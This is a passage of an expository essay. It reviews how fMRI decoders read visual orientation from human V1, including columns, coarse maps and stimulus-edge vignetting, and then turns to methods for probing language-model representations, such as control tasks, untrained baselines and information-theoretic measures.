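Freeman's group also tested the role of columns directly. In two participants, they moved the scanner's slices by 1 mm, half a voxel, on every other run, so that each voxel covered a different sample of columns. A decoder trained at one slice position was equally accurate at the other. Near-perfect accuracy for spirals could have hidden a loss, but accuracy for gratings was much lower and did not fall either.

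Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) argue in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* that this shift should have eliminated decoding if decoding depended on columns. That seems too strong, because a 2 mm voxel moved by 1 mm still contains half of its original tissue. It should therefore keep part of any preference that comes from a chance surplus of columns tuned to one orientation. If the fine-scale account is right, accuracy should drop, but perhaps only modestly, and two participants may be too few to detect the drop.

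Alink and colleagues found that shifting their own data by 1 mm significantly lowered accuracy for four of the six sets of voxels they tried, and that a 6 mm shift brought all six close to chance. But they shifted the images after the scan by averaging adjacent voxels, which also blurs the data, so the loss at 1 mm could come from the blur. It could also come from sensitivity differences between voxels, which a shift misaligns even when the underlying preference is smooth.

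### Opposite preferences in one patch

Alink and colleagues found the intermingled preferences they reported in 2017 by reanalyzing the 2013 scans with a method designed to account for voxels' unequal sensitivity. A voxel's sensitivity can strengthen or weaken its preference but should not reverse it. If orientation information came only from coarse maps, all the voxels in a small patch of V1 should prefer the same grating, apart from noise.

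The researchers selected four patches, each representing the middle of one quarter of the visual field. At these locations, one grating is radial and the other is tangential (perpendicular to the radial direction), while one spiral is vertical and the other is horizontal. They sorted the voxels into sets by preference using only the training data, trained a separate decoder on each set, and tested it on the remaining data.

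| Voxels used | Gratings | Spirals |
|---|---|---|
| All voxels in the four patches | 74% | 68% |
| Those with the expected coarse preference (radial or vertical) | 75% | 68% |
| Those with the opposite preference (tangential or horizontal) | 63% | 56% |

Noise must have put some voxels in the wrong set, but that can't explain the bottom row. A radial-preferring voxel that looked tangential during training would tend to return to its true preference in the test data and push the decoder toward wrong answers. The opposite preferences were also common, with 44% of voxels preferring the tangential grating and 42% the horizontal spiral, though these counts include voxels mislabelled because of noise.

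Pooling the four patches can make a bias shared by all of V1 look like mixing within each patch. If all of V1 responded slightly more to right-tilted gratings, voxels would look radial in the upper right and tangential in the upper left. Alink and colleagues therefore also tested, in each patch alone, whether the voxels' preferences in the training data recurred in the test data. They did for 10 of the 16 combinations of patch and preference. Those 16 form eight opposing pairs, one for gratings and one for spirals in each patch, so both preferences must have recurred in at least two pairs. This is evidence of local mixing, but weaker than the pooled accuracies suggest.

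The finding only partly supports the fine-scale account. It makes it unlikely that a smooth radial map and a smooth vertical map supply all the information, but it shows mixing between whole voxels, which is not direct evidence about structure inside them. Alink and colleagues suspect that the mixing comes from veins about as wide as a voxel, whose branches happen to drain more columns of one preference than another. The signal would then begin in columns, but the decoder would read a pattern of blood vessels. Roth and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't involve columns, in which the grey lines between the tiles, present even in the unswapped patterns, added edges that should produce a mixture of radial and tangential preferences.

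### What a balanced pair leaves in

Balancing is also very sensitive to errors in the assumed bias. If a voxel's preferred orientation is δ degrees away from radial, its responses to the two spirals differ by 2A sin 2δ. At 10 degrees, the difference is about a third of its maximum. A decoder that combines hundreds of voxels can use much smaller differences, so the spirals could remain decodable if the bias is only roughly radial.

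Mannion's group and Alink's also could not have solved the problem by choosing a pair of orientations balanced for both known biases. Two orientations at right angles cancel a preference only if the preferred direction is halfway between them. There are two such halfway directions, at right angles to each other, so a pair can cancel both a radial and a vertical preference only where the radial direction is vertical or horizontal, which is directly above, below, left or right of the centre of gaze. Everywhere else, a pair that cancels one preference leaves some of the other.

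An experimenter can run several pairs of stimuli, each balanced against a different bias, as Alink and colleagues did with gratings and spirals. If decoding succeeds on both pairs, neither radial bias nor vertical preference alone can explain it. But radial bias could still separate the gratings while vertical preference separates the spirals. A preference that nobody has measured yet could also explain the result. In 2009, spiral decoding looked like evidence for columns largely because radial bias was the coarse preference that researchers had in mind.

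## How the edge of a stimulus can imitate orientation tuning

The experiments so far looked for an orientation preference in the cortex, either in the columns inside each voxel or in a map across V1. In 2014, Carlson used a simulation to show that a decoder might work without either. Experimenters show gratings inside a ring or disc on a blank background. At the edge, where the stripes stop, V1's response can depend on their orientation even if no part of V1 prefers one orientation to another.

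### A simulated cortex with no preferences

Kriegeskorte describes Carlson's simulation in the published reviews of Roth and colleagues' paper. Every simulated voxel contained the same set of filters, with all orientations equally represented. The filters' average response to a grating was still larger where the stripes met the edge of the ring at right angles than where they ran along it. This happened whether the edge was hard or faded gradually into the background.

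Stripes meet the edge of a ring at right angles wherever they point toward the centre of gaze. Carlson's voxels therefore showed the radial bias that Freeman and colleagues had measured in 2011, although the simulated cortex had no built-in preference for radial stripes.

Clifford and Mannion suggested in 2015 that an artifact of the simulation had produced the result. Roth and colleagues designed their 2018 model to rule this out. Its filters cover position, orientation and stripe width evenly, so that no orientation gets more total weight than another. They gave the model the gratings from the 2011 experiment, which filled a ring between 5 and 9 degrees from the centre of gaze, and summed the responses of all its orientation filters at each position. The radial bias appeared again. They explained its cause and named the effect stimulus vignetting.

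### What an aperture adds to a grating

Any image can be written as a sum of plain gratings, called its Fourier description. Each grating has its own orientation, strength and spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field). The sum for an endless grating contains only that grating. Showing the grating through an aperture adds others, and the orientation of the aperture's edge relative to the stripes determines which ones.

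The algebra is simplest if the contrast rises and falls in a smooth wave instead of stopping at an edge. Take vertical stripes of frequency f, whose brightness varies with horizontal position x as cos 2πfx, and let the contrast vary more slowly, with frequency m. If the contrast changes from top to bottom (position y), the stripes cross the bands of low contrast at right angles:

(1 + cos 2πmy) cos 2πfx = cos 2πfx + ½ cos 2π(fx + my) + ½ cos 2π(fx − my)

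If it changes from left to right, the stripes run along those bands:

(1 + cos 2πmx) cos 2πfx = cos 2πfx + ½ cos 2π(f + m)x + ½ cos 2π(f − m)x

Each image is the original grating plus two weaker ones. Suppose f is 1 cycle per degree and m is 0.3. When the stripes cross the bands, one extra grating is tilted about 17 degrees to the left of vertical and the other 17 degrees to the right, and both have a frequency of √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04. When the stripes run along the bands, the extra gratings stay vertical but have frequencies of 1.3 and 0.7.

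Suppose a voxel responds equally to all orientations, but only to frequencies between 0.8 and 1.2, and its response is the sum of the squared strengths of the gratings in that range. Its response is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5 when the stripes cross the bands, and 1 when they run along them. The voxel responds 50% more strongly when the stripes cross the bands, even though it has no orientation preference. Real neurons don't have such sharp frequency limits, so the actual difference would be smaller.

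An aperture's edge acts like many such waves of contrast at once, so it adds a continuous spread of gratings instead of just two. Directly above the centre of gaze, the edges of a ring are horizontal, so vertical stripes cross them and evoke the larger response. Directly to the right, the edges are vertical, so horizontal stripes do. Stripes that cross the edges evoke the larger response all the way around the ring, which produces a complete radial map.

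The effect depends on the voxel being selective for spatial frequency. Gardner and Merriam (2021), in *Population Models, Not Analyses, of Human Neuroscience Measurements*, therefore argue that decoding a grating's orientation in this way is evidence of tuning for spatial frequency, and that treating it as evidence of orientation tuning is a category error. By the same reasoning, the bias should reverse for stripes finer than those the voxel responds to best. If f is 1.3 in the example, stripes that cross the bands produce extra gratings at 1.33, which the voxel does not respond to, while stripes that run along the bands produce one at 1.0, in the middle of its range.

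### Why single neurons would not have revealed it

Gardner and Merriam also show that a single V1 neuron should have the opposite bias from a voxel. A V1 neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to, is usually longer in the direction of the stripes it prefers. At the edge of a grating, the neuron should respond most when the edge is parallel to those stripes, so on a ring it should prefer tangential stripes. But a voxel pools neurons that together cover all orientations within a limited range of frequencies, as in the example, and the pooled response has a radial bias.

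Neurons with round receptive fields have no orientation preference, but they would produce the same pooled response. Such neurons are typical of the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the eye and V1. Ling and colleagues decoded orientation from the human LGN in 2015, which suggested that neurons there are tuned to orientation. Roth and colleagues point out that the gratings in that study also filled a ring, so vignetting may have made the decoding possible.

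They raise the same doubt about a 2016 study that recorded orientation tuning in the mouse LGN with gratings that filled a screen 75 degrees wide. Mouse receptive fields are at least ten times larger than those of primates, so many of them may have overlapped the edges of the screen. A mistaken inference from decoding could therefore lead to a false conclusion about the LGN. In V1 the conclusion is still true, because physiologists had already found tuned neurons there.

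### Why blurring the edge did not help

Freeman and colleagues found in 2011 that the map survived blurred borders, and they took this as evidence that the edges had not produced it. Blurring removes the sharp line where the stripes stop, but the effect doesn't require one. The smooth wave of contrast in the example has no sharp line and still adds gratings that depend on the orientation of the stripes.

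Blurring an edge makes the contrast change more gradually, but over a larger part of the visual field. The ring was also only 4 degrees wide, so all of it was close to a border. Roth and colleagues later tested this directly by scanning people while they viewed contrast patterns with hard edges and smooth ones with no edges. Both produced similar amounts of vignetting.

### Changing the frame but not the stripes

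If vignetting produces the radial map, a frame with edges running in a different direction should produce a different map. Roth and colleagues tested this with 13 people, using gratings that turned through 16 orientations, as in 2011. They multiplied each grating by a second pattern, called a modulator, that set the contrast at each point. The modulator was rings around the centre of gaze in half the runs and wedges pointing toward the centre in the other half. It stayed the same throughout a run, so it could not by itself make the response rise and fall as the grating turned.

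The model predicted a radial bias for the rings. It predicted a tangential bias for the wedges, because their edges point toward the centre of gaze and stripes that cross them are tangential. The scans showed both biases. Voxels that preferred one orientation with the rings tended to prefer the perpendicular orientation with the wedges.

Decoding showed the same reversal. A decoder trained and tested on the same modulator was highly accurate and passed a permutation test (p < 0.001). When the researchers trained it on one modulator and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell below chance. A decoder that had learned nothing relevant to the new images would have scored near chance, but this one was systematically wrong because vertical stripes seen through wedges evoked a pattern similar to that of horizontal stripes seen through rings. When the researchers shifted the orientation labels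 for one modulator by 90 degrees, accuracy rose well above chance again.

Roth and colleagues also plotted the response patterns so that similar patterns lay close together. For each modulator, the 16 orientations formed a ring in order, which could easily look like evidence that V1 encodes orientation. But when both modulators were in the same plot, identical orientations lay far apart and orientations at right angles lay close together, until the researchers shifted the labels.

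Decoding was slightly less accurate when the decoder was trained on one modulator and tested on the other with shifted labels than when it was trained and tested on the same modulator (p = 0.046). This might be because both kinds of stimulus had the same circular inner and outer borders, so some voxels should have kept the same preference. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the signal could also contain some orientation information unrelated to the frame.

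The reversal shows that the bias depends on the frame, but it doesn't prove that the spread of frequencies is the only cause. Activity around a V1 neuron's receptive field suppresses its response, often most strongly at the two ends of the field along the neuron's preferred orientation. A stimulus edge that cuts across that orientation removes stimulation from one end, which reduces the suppression. Roth and colleagues note that this too would produce a radial bias in a ring. The bias should also turn with the frame, but unlike vignetting in their model, this mechanism requires neurons tuned to orientation.

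They also repeated the experiment with smaller voxels. If columns contributed to the signal, their contribution should grow as each voxel covers fewer columns, while vignetting should change little. Eight of the 13 people were scanned in a stronger scanner, with voxels 1.2 or 0.9 mm wide, and their results were much the same as those with voxels about 2 mm wide.

### Whether decoding needs the edge

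These experiments show that vignetting can produce a decodable orientation signal, but not how much it contributed to earlier results. The rings and wedges put contrast changes all over the stimulus, so vignetting was much more widespread than with an ordinary grating. Kriegeskorte pointed out in his review that Kamitani and Tong's gratings filled a wide ring, between 1.5 and 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. Receptive fields are also smaller near the centre of gaze, so the interior of that ring may have been largely free of vignetting.

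Carlson himself helped test whether decoding requires the edge. In *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding* (2017), Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues estimated which part of the visual field each voxel responded to, and measured how well they could decode orientation at different places in a large ring-shaped grating. Decoding worked across the whole grating. Vignetting predicts a peak in accuracy at both the inner and outer edges, but accuracy peaked only for voxels that overlapped the inner edge. The voxels with the largest decoder weights were scattered roughly at random, with a slight tendency to lie nearer the centre of gaze.

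The scattered weights are weak evidence, since a decoder can give a large weight to a voxel that only helps cancel noise. The missing peak is a better objection. In their reply to the reviewers, Roth and colleagues argue that no experiment of this kind can show that decoding works without vignetting, because a voxel centred far from an edge may still respond to it weakly. Failing to detect such a response does not prove its absence, and a decoder can combine many responses that are too weak to detect individually. This could explain why decoding worked in the middle of the grating, but not why the peak was missing, because a weak influence extending inward from the outer edge should be stronger at the edge itself.

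The reviewers also questioned how well the model fitted the scans. Roth and colleagues used the model to predict each voxel's preferred orientation from the position and size of its receptive field. The predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.26 for the rings and 0.20 for the wedges. De Lange thought it bold to call vignetting a primary source of the coarse bias based on these correlations, and Kriegeskorte noted that even a terrible model can be highly significant while explaining very little. Roth and colleagues removed the sentence, but the published paper still describes vignetting as the predominant source of orientation information in voxels of 1 mm or larger.

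Some of the shortfall must come from noise, since the comparison required aligning scans from several sessions and estimating every voxel's receptive field. It is hard to say how much without an estimate of how well a perfect model could have done. The reversal between rings and wedges is stronger evidence for vignetting, because it doesn't depend on predicting individual voxels accurately.

Vignetting at a circular edge also cannot explain how decoders tell opposite spirals apart. Both spirals meet the edge at 45 degrees, on opposite sides of the radial direction, so a voxel that sums equally over orientations should respond equally to both. Freeman's group had explained spiral decoding by the preference for vertical orientations near the centre of gaze, and Roth and colleagues cite that preference as a sign that the coarse bias has more than one source.

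Some claims based on the 2005 experiments do not depend on the source of the signal. Kamitani and Tong also found that when people attended to one of two overlapping orientations, a decoder could identify the attended one. Roth and colleagues accept that this shows attention affects V1, whether the decoder relies on columns, a coarse map or the edge.

### A real orientation map in natural scenes

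Kay, the third reviewer, thought the main lesson was that experimenters who use classifiers need to rule out unintended features of the stimulus, for example with an explicit computational model. Four years later, Kay did this with Roth and Merriam in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (2022). They used photographs instead of trying to design a grating without vignetting, and calculated how a voxel with no orientation preference would respond to each photograph.

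The scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 different photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. The researchers passed every photograph through a bank of filters for different orientations and spatial frequencies, and measured the output in the part of the image that each voxel responds to. They fitted two models to each voxel's responses. The constrained model summed the filter outputs across all orientations at each frequency before fitting, so it could capture vignetting but not orientation tuning. The full model gave every orientation its own weight.

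The two models predicted new responses almost equally well, with a mean R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.0310 for the constrained model and 0.0311 for the full model. In the median voxel, the constrained model did slightly better, at 0.0212 against 0.0204. These averages alone might suggest that V1 voxels have no measurable orientation tuning.

But the full model had 57 parameters and the constrained model only 8, so the full model was more likely to overfit. Overfitting should matter less in voxels with a clear signal, where any real tuning should give the full model an advantage. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the full model tended to perform better relative to the constrained one in voxels with a clearer signal, as judged from a separate scan used to map receptive fields (r = 0.24).

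They then used the fitted weights to predict each voxel's preferred grating orientation. The preferences varied smoothly across the visual field and were roughly radial. The match to a radial map was closest between 2 and 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, and near the horizontal and vertical lines through it. They found no sign of the vertical preference reported in 2013, but the signal near the centre of gaze was too poor to rule it out.

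The full model's extra parameters might still have been capturing vignetting. To check this, the researchers subtracted what the constrained model could explain from each voxel's responses and fitted the full model to what was left. The map of preferred orientations was nearly identical. They also fitted the full model to the constrained model's predictions, which contained vignetting but no orientation tuning, and found no orderly map.

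These checks depend on how accurate the constrained model is. If real neurons respond to contrast changes in ways the filters do not capture, some of that response would remain after the subtraction. For example, the researchers acknowledge that how a model scales its filter outputs can change the size and extent of vignetting, though they doubt this would alter their main results. But such an error would produce a radial map only if it varied with orientation across the visual field in just the right way, which seems less likely than a real preference.

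The fMRI signal in V1 probably does encode orientation, as researchers had believed, and at a coarse scale. But their decoding accuracies had not shown this, because the same gratings could have produced above-chance accuracy even if no voxel had an overall orientation preference. The evidence for encoding came from comparing two models that differed only in whether they could represent orientation, and their average scores were almost the same.

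The researchers write in the abstract that their findings "settle a long-standing debate", but this claim applies only to whether fMRI can detect orientation tuning beyond vignetting. They say in the discussion that their study does not directly bear on whether decoders rely on fine or coarse patterns. They did not train a decoder, and they think columns and coarse maps probably both contribute to the signal, in proportions that depend on the scanner, voxel size and stimulus.

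### Evidence from mice

Recordings from individual neurons have since confirmed that edges can create apparent orientation tuning. In 2023, *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* reported on 363 neurons from six mice. The neurons were in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals directly from the eye. They responded more strongly and more selectively for orientation when the edge of a grating fell within their receptive fields.

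*Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* (Kuo, Gardner and Merriam, 2025) reproduced much of the mouse data with simulated neurons that had fixed, round receptive fields. In both the simulation and one set of 53 recorded neurons, most neurons preferred vertical stripes when the aperture was horizontal and horizontal stripes when it was vertical. Without an aperture, their preferences were random.

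In the mice, coarse stripes (0.04 and 0.08 cycles per degree) evoked the largest responses where they crossed the edge, while fine stripes (0.32) did so where they ran along it. The simulation also reproduced this expected reversal, but it had already reversed at 0.16 cycles per degree, where the recordings were mixed. Some mouse neurons kept their orientation preference whatever the aperture, and Kuo and colleagues could reproduce these only with elongated receptive fields that were themselves tuned to orientation.

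Kuo and colleagues conclude that the edge is the main source of orientation selectivity in human fMRI too, and that real tuning accounts for only a small share of the response. They base the second claim on the finding that orientation explained little of the variance in responses to natural scenes. But photographs differ greatly in contrast and detail, which probably causes much of the variation in V1's responses to them. Experiments with gratings usually vary orientation while keeping contrast and stripe width the same. Orientation tuning could therefore explain very little of the response to photographs and still supply a substantial part of what a decoder uses to tell gratings apart.

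### Imaging the columns directly

Few researchers now doubt that coarse patterns are enough to decode orientation, or that the edge of a grating can produce such a pattern. They still disagree about whether orientation columns also contribute to decoding at ordinary voxel sizes. A scan fine enough to show the columns would help resolve this, because researchers could use it to calculate how unevenly a larger voxel samples them.

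A few groups have had some success in imaging columns. Yacoub and colleagues, for example, mapped orientation columns in human V1 in 2008. But Gardner and Merriam wrote in 2021 that routine and repeatable measurement had proved elusive, and more recent results are mixed. In *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI* (2025), Olman tried to measure orientation preferences at different depths and positions in V1 using voxels 0.6 mm wide, but could not detect the columns. Roth and colleagues estimate that a full cycle of orientation columns in humans spans about 2 mm, so 0.6 mm voxels should be small enough in principle. The failure more likely comes from noise, or from blood vessels that blur the signal.

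In *Ultra-high resolution Functional and Anatomical imaging in humans at 10.5T*, Vizioli, Moeller and colleagues consider the usual 0.8 mm voxels only marginally adequate for studying structures such as columns. They report that functional imaging is feasible with 0.35 mm voxels, which have about a twelfth of the volume. But smaller voxels do not remove the blurring by blood vessels.

Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026) examined that problem in the columns for the two eyes, which are about 1 mm wide in humans (*Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth*). They scanned five people with 0.8 mm voxels, using two techniques that measure blood oxygen and one that measures blood volume. With each technique, they could decode which eye had received the stimulus. Signals from the two eyes are most separate in the middle layer of V1, where they arrive, so decoding should have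 been most accurate in the deeper part of the cortex. But blood draining from there through veins carries some of the signal toward the surface, and this affected how accuracy varied with depth for all three techniques. Haenelt and colleagues still describe the spatial scale of the information decoders use as unknown.

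## Control tasks: comparing a probe with one trained on random labels

Researchers in the orientation dispute looked for the confound in the stimulus or the cortex, whereas people who probe language models first suspected the probe itself. Their probes are often small neural networks trained on nearly a million labelled words. Such a probe might learn the grammar from its own training data and use the activations only to identify each word.

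In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained the same kind of probe on a second task with random labels, which the language model could not have learned, and compared its scores on the two tasks.

### Learning the task from the words

Linguists distinguish word *types* from *tokens*. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. Many types nearly always have the same part of speech, so tagging each word without using the rest of the sentence works quite well. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave every word the tag it had most often in the training data, which was correct for 89.9% of tokens in news text.

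A probe can also combine word identity with other information in the activations. Suppose a layer separates nouns from all other words but doesn't separate verbs from adjectives. If the activations also reveal the word, the probe can learn from its training labels that "eat" is a verb and "green" is an adjective. It will then score as if the layer distinguished all three parts of speech.

### Building a control task

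Each control task is built from a real task and has the same set of possible answers. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang proceed as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, independently of the others. They draw from the 45 real tags in proportion to how often each occurs.
3. Give every token the tag drawn for its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe on these labels with the same design and settings as the real one, and test it on new sentences.

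Take a language with three tags, and suppose the draw comes out like this:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| dogs | noun | noun |
| run | verb or noun | determiner |
| like | verb or preposition | verb |

Suppose the probe trains on "the dogs run" and is tested on "dogs like the run". On the control task, each word keeps the same random tag, so the probe can get "dogs", "the" and "run" right by memorization. It can only guess the tag for "like", which wasn't in the training sentence. Its highest expected score is therefore the share of test tokens whose types appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Memorization is less reliable on the real task because "run" is a verb in the training sentence and a noun in the test sentence, so the probe needs information about context.

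Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes each get all four real tags right, but the first gets one of the four control tags right and the second gets three, their selectivities are 100 − 25 = 75 points and 100 − 75 = 25 points. The second probe is better at memorising words, so its perfect score on the real task is weaker evidence about the layer.

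Hewitt and Liang's other task was to predict dependency edges. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root of the sentence attaches to another word, called its head. In "dogs like the run", "dogs" and "run" attach to "like", and "the" attaches to "run". The probe has to pick the position of each word's head. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. If "the" is assigned the third rule, its control label in "dogs like the run" is position 4. The control uses rules rather than fixed random positions because sentences differ in length.

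In a permutation test, the shuffled labels vary from token to token, so even a flexible probe scores around chance. A control task gives every token of a word the same random label, so a flexible probe can learn the labels and apply them to new tokens of the same words. The control score therefore measures how well this probe can memorise words from this layer.

### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

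Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo has a word-level layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, and two contextual layers above it, where it does. They trained probes on the first contextual layer with 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated news text.

The simplest probe was linear for tags and bilinear for edges, which involve pairs of words. The bilinear probe scored each pair by a weighted sum of products of the two words' activations. The other probes were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracies in percent, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

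| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the MLPs score almost the same on the real tags, but the MLPs are far better at learning random tags. Their extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from memorising words. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so using a linear probe does not prevent memorisation.

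Researchers often try to keep probes simple with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. At a rate of 0.4, dropout made the MLPs slightly less selective on tags (from 4.5 to 4.1 and from 4.2 to 3.4), but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity on edges from 6.6 to 16.7. The failure on MLPs makes sense, because people use dropout to stop a model from fitting patterns that don't carry over to new data, and a memorised list of words still works on test sentences that contain the same words.

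Shrinking the MLP worked much better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also helped for tags, but it reduced accuracy too much for edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity on edges from −0.7 to 6.2, while its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Stopping training early made little difference for tags.

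### When selectivity reverses a comparison

Several groups had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggested that the first represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang found the same difference in accuracy, but selectivity was higher for the second layer. These are the results for the linear tagging probe, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns. The untrained layer is a contextual layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word-level layer.

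| Layer | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes score higher on the first layer because it is closer to the input, which makes word identity easier to read from it. They describe the second layer as more selective with every probe, but the bilinear probe on edges had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

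The ranking for tags reverses entirely because the second layer does 6 points worse on the random task; it is no better on the real one. That is a reason to doubt the ranking by accuracy, but it does not establish the opposite ranking. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the method, Hewitt writes that the result "merely reopens the question". *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) returned to it with a method that gives the probe the word-level vector separately and measures only what a layer adds. The first layer was still ahead on parts of speech, by 0.02 bits instead of 0.04. Easier access to word identity therefore seems to explain part of the first layer's advantage, but ranking the layers by selectivity would have given the wrong order.

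### Comparing with an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman had used a different baseline a year before. They ran the same probe on a trained network and on one of the same design with random weights, and attributed the difference in accuracy to what the network had learned:

effect of training = accuracy on the trained network − accuracy on the untrained network

The untrained network did surprisingly well when the probe had all the labelled data, reaching about 93.8% on parts of speech, compared with 96.9% for the best trained language model. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe only 1% of the labelled sentences, the trained model still reached 94.8%, but the untrained one fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% achieved by giving each word its most common tag with the same amount of data.

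They suspected that, with enough examples, the probe could work out the neighbouring words from the untrained network's activations and memorise which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to identify the words at nearby positions. These probes were more accurate on untrained networks than on any trained one. Neighbouring words were therefore harder to decode from the trained networks, yet probes on those networks still tagged words more accurately. This is good evidence that the trained networks' advantage did not come from memorising word combinations.

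The same result shows a weakness of the baseline. An untrained network may score highly because it keeps word identity easy to decode, and a trained network may lose some of that information while it learns grammar. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's then understates what training added. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a one-layer MLP tagged 97.1% of words correctly from the untrained layer and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, which would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained layer and 8.8 on the second. The probe could rely less on word identity in the second layer, so it must have used other information there.

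Random weights also differ from trained ones in many ways at once. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image networks, starting with random weights and copying over one property of the trained weights at a time. Copying the singular vectors, which are the directions along which the weights stretch or shrink their input, made the input easier to reconstruct in 11 of 13 models. Copying how much they stretch or shrink it tended to make reconstruction harder. A plain comparison of trained and random weights would combine these opposite effects into one number.

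### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising. If probing is supposed to reveal how much information a representation contains, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information. For a tag T and a representation R, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

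where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and can make perfect use of it.

A probe gives an estimate of the second term. If the probe assigns probability q to the correct tag, its loss is −log₂ q bits, and its average loss can never be lower than H(T | R). So

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average loss of the probe

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had an average loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have given a bound of only 3.11. By this reasoning, we should always use the most accurate probe we can train, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the information.

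Pimentel and colleagues then show that the measure has an odd consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information (a theorem called the data-processing inequality), so the vectors can't contain more about the tags than S does. If no two sentences get exactly the same vectors, which is almost certain, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so they can't contain less either:

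I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two amounts are equal for any network, trained or not, that gives different sentences different representations. The result from a perfect probe would therefore depend on the language and not on which of these networks was probed.

In place of control tasks, they propose control functions, which remove something from the representation. Their control function c keeps only the word's identity and replaces it with a vector that ignores context. What the context adds is the gain:

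gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated this for 11 languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. With fastText, a standard set of word vectors, as the control, the gain for parts of speech was positive in only five languages. In English it was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. In Finnish it was −0.06 bits, which should be impossible, because BERT's vectors determine the word and so can't contain less information than the word alone. The probe evidently had trouble extracting information from BERT's vectors that was easy to extract from fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that researchers find a rigorous way to measure *ease of extraction*.

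That concession seems to me the strongest reply to their own argument about probe strength, and Hewitt and colleagues develop it.

 An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The plain text is still far more useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing, not that probing is pointless. They measure what a chosen family of probes V can extract:

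I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family V can reach, with or without R. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two losses is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, encryption destroys nearly all of this difference, and a network can increase it by making information more accessible. However, every result depends on the choice of V.

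Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. Each word in a control task has only one possible tag, so the task is unlike real language and no method can beat a lookup table. They also ask why we should penalise memorisation, given that people memorise a great deal when learning a language. But a control task is meant to measure how well a probe can memorise such a table, and that memory belongs to the probe, not to the network under study. Their warning about weak probes is more serious. Hewitt and Liang themselves found that MLPs predicted dependency edges more accurately than the bilinear probe even after tuning for selectivity, and accept that a bilinear probe may miss some information about syntax.

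In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found that the two kinds of control, randomising the labels and randomising the representation, are equivalent ways to choose a probe, both in theory and in experiments.

Pimentel soon moved away from judging probes by accuracy alone. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues that accuracy and simplicity each give absurd results when used alone. Judging only by accuracy turns probing into a contest to build the best tagger, while judging only by simplicity makes the best representation a one-hot vector, which identifies the word and contains nothing else. The paper recommends plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, and using harder tasks. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the structure of the whole sentence, BERT was clearly ahead of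 fastText in English.

### Measuring the length of a description

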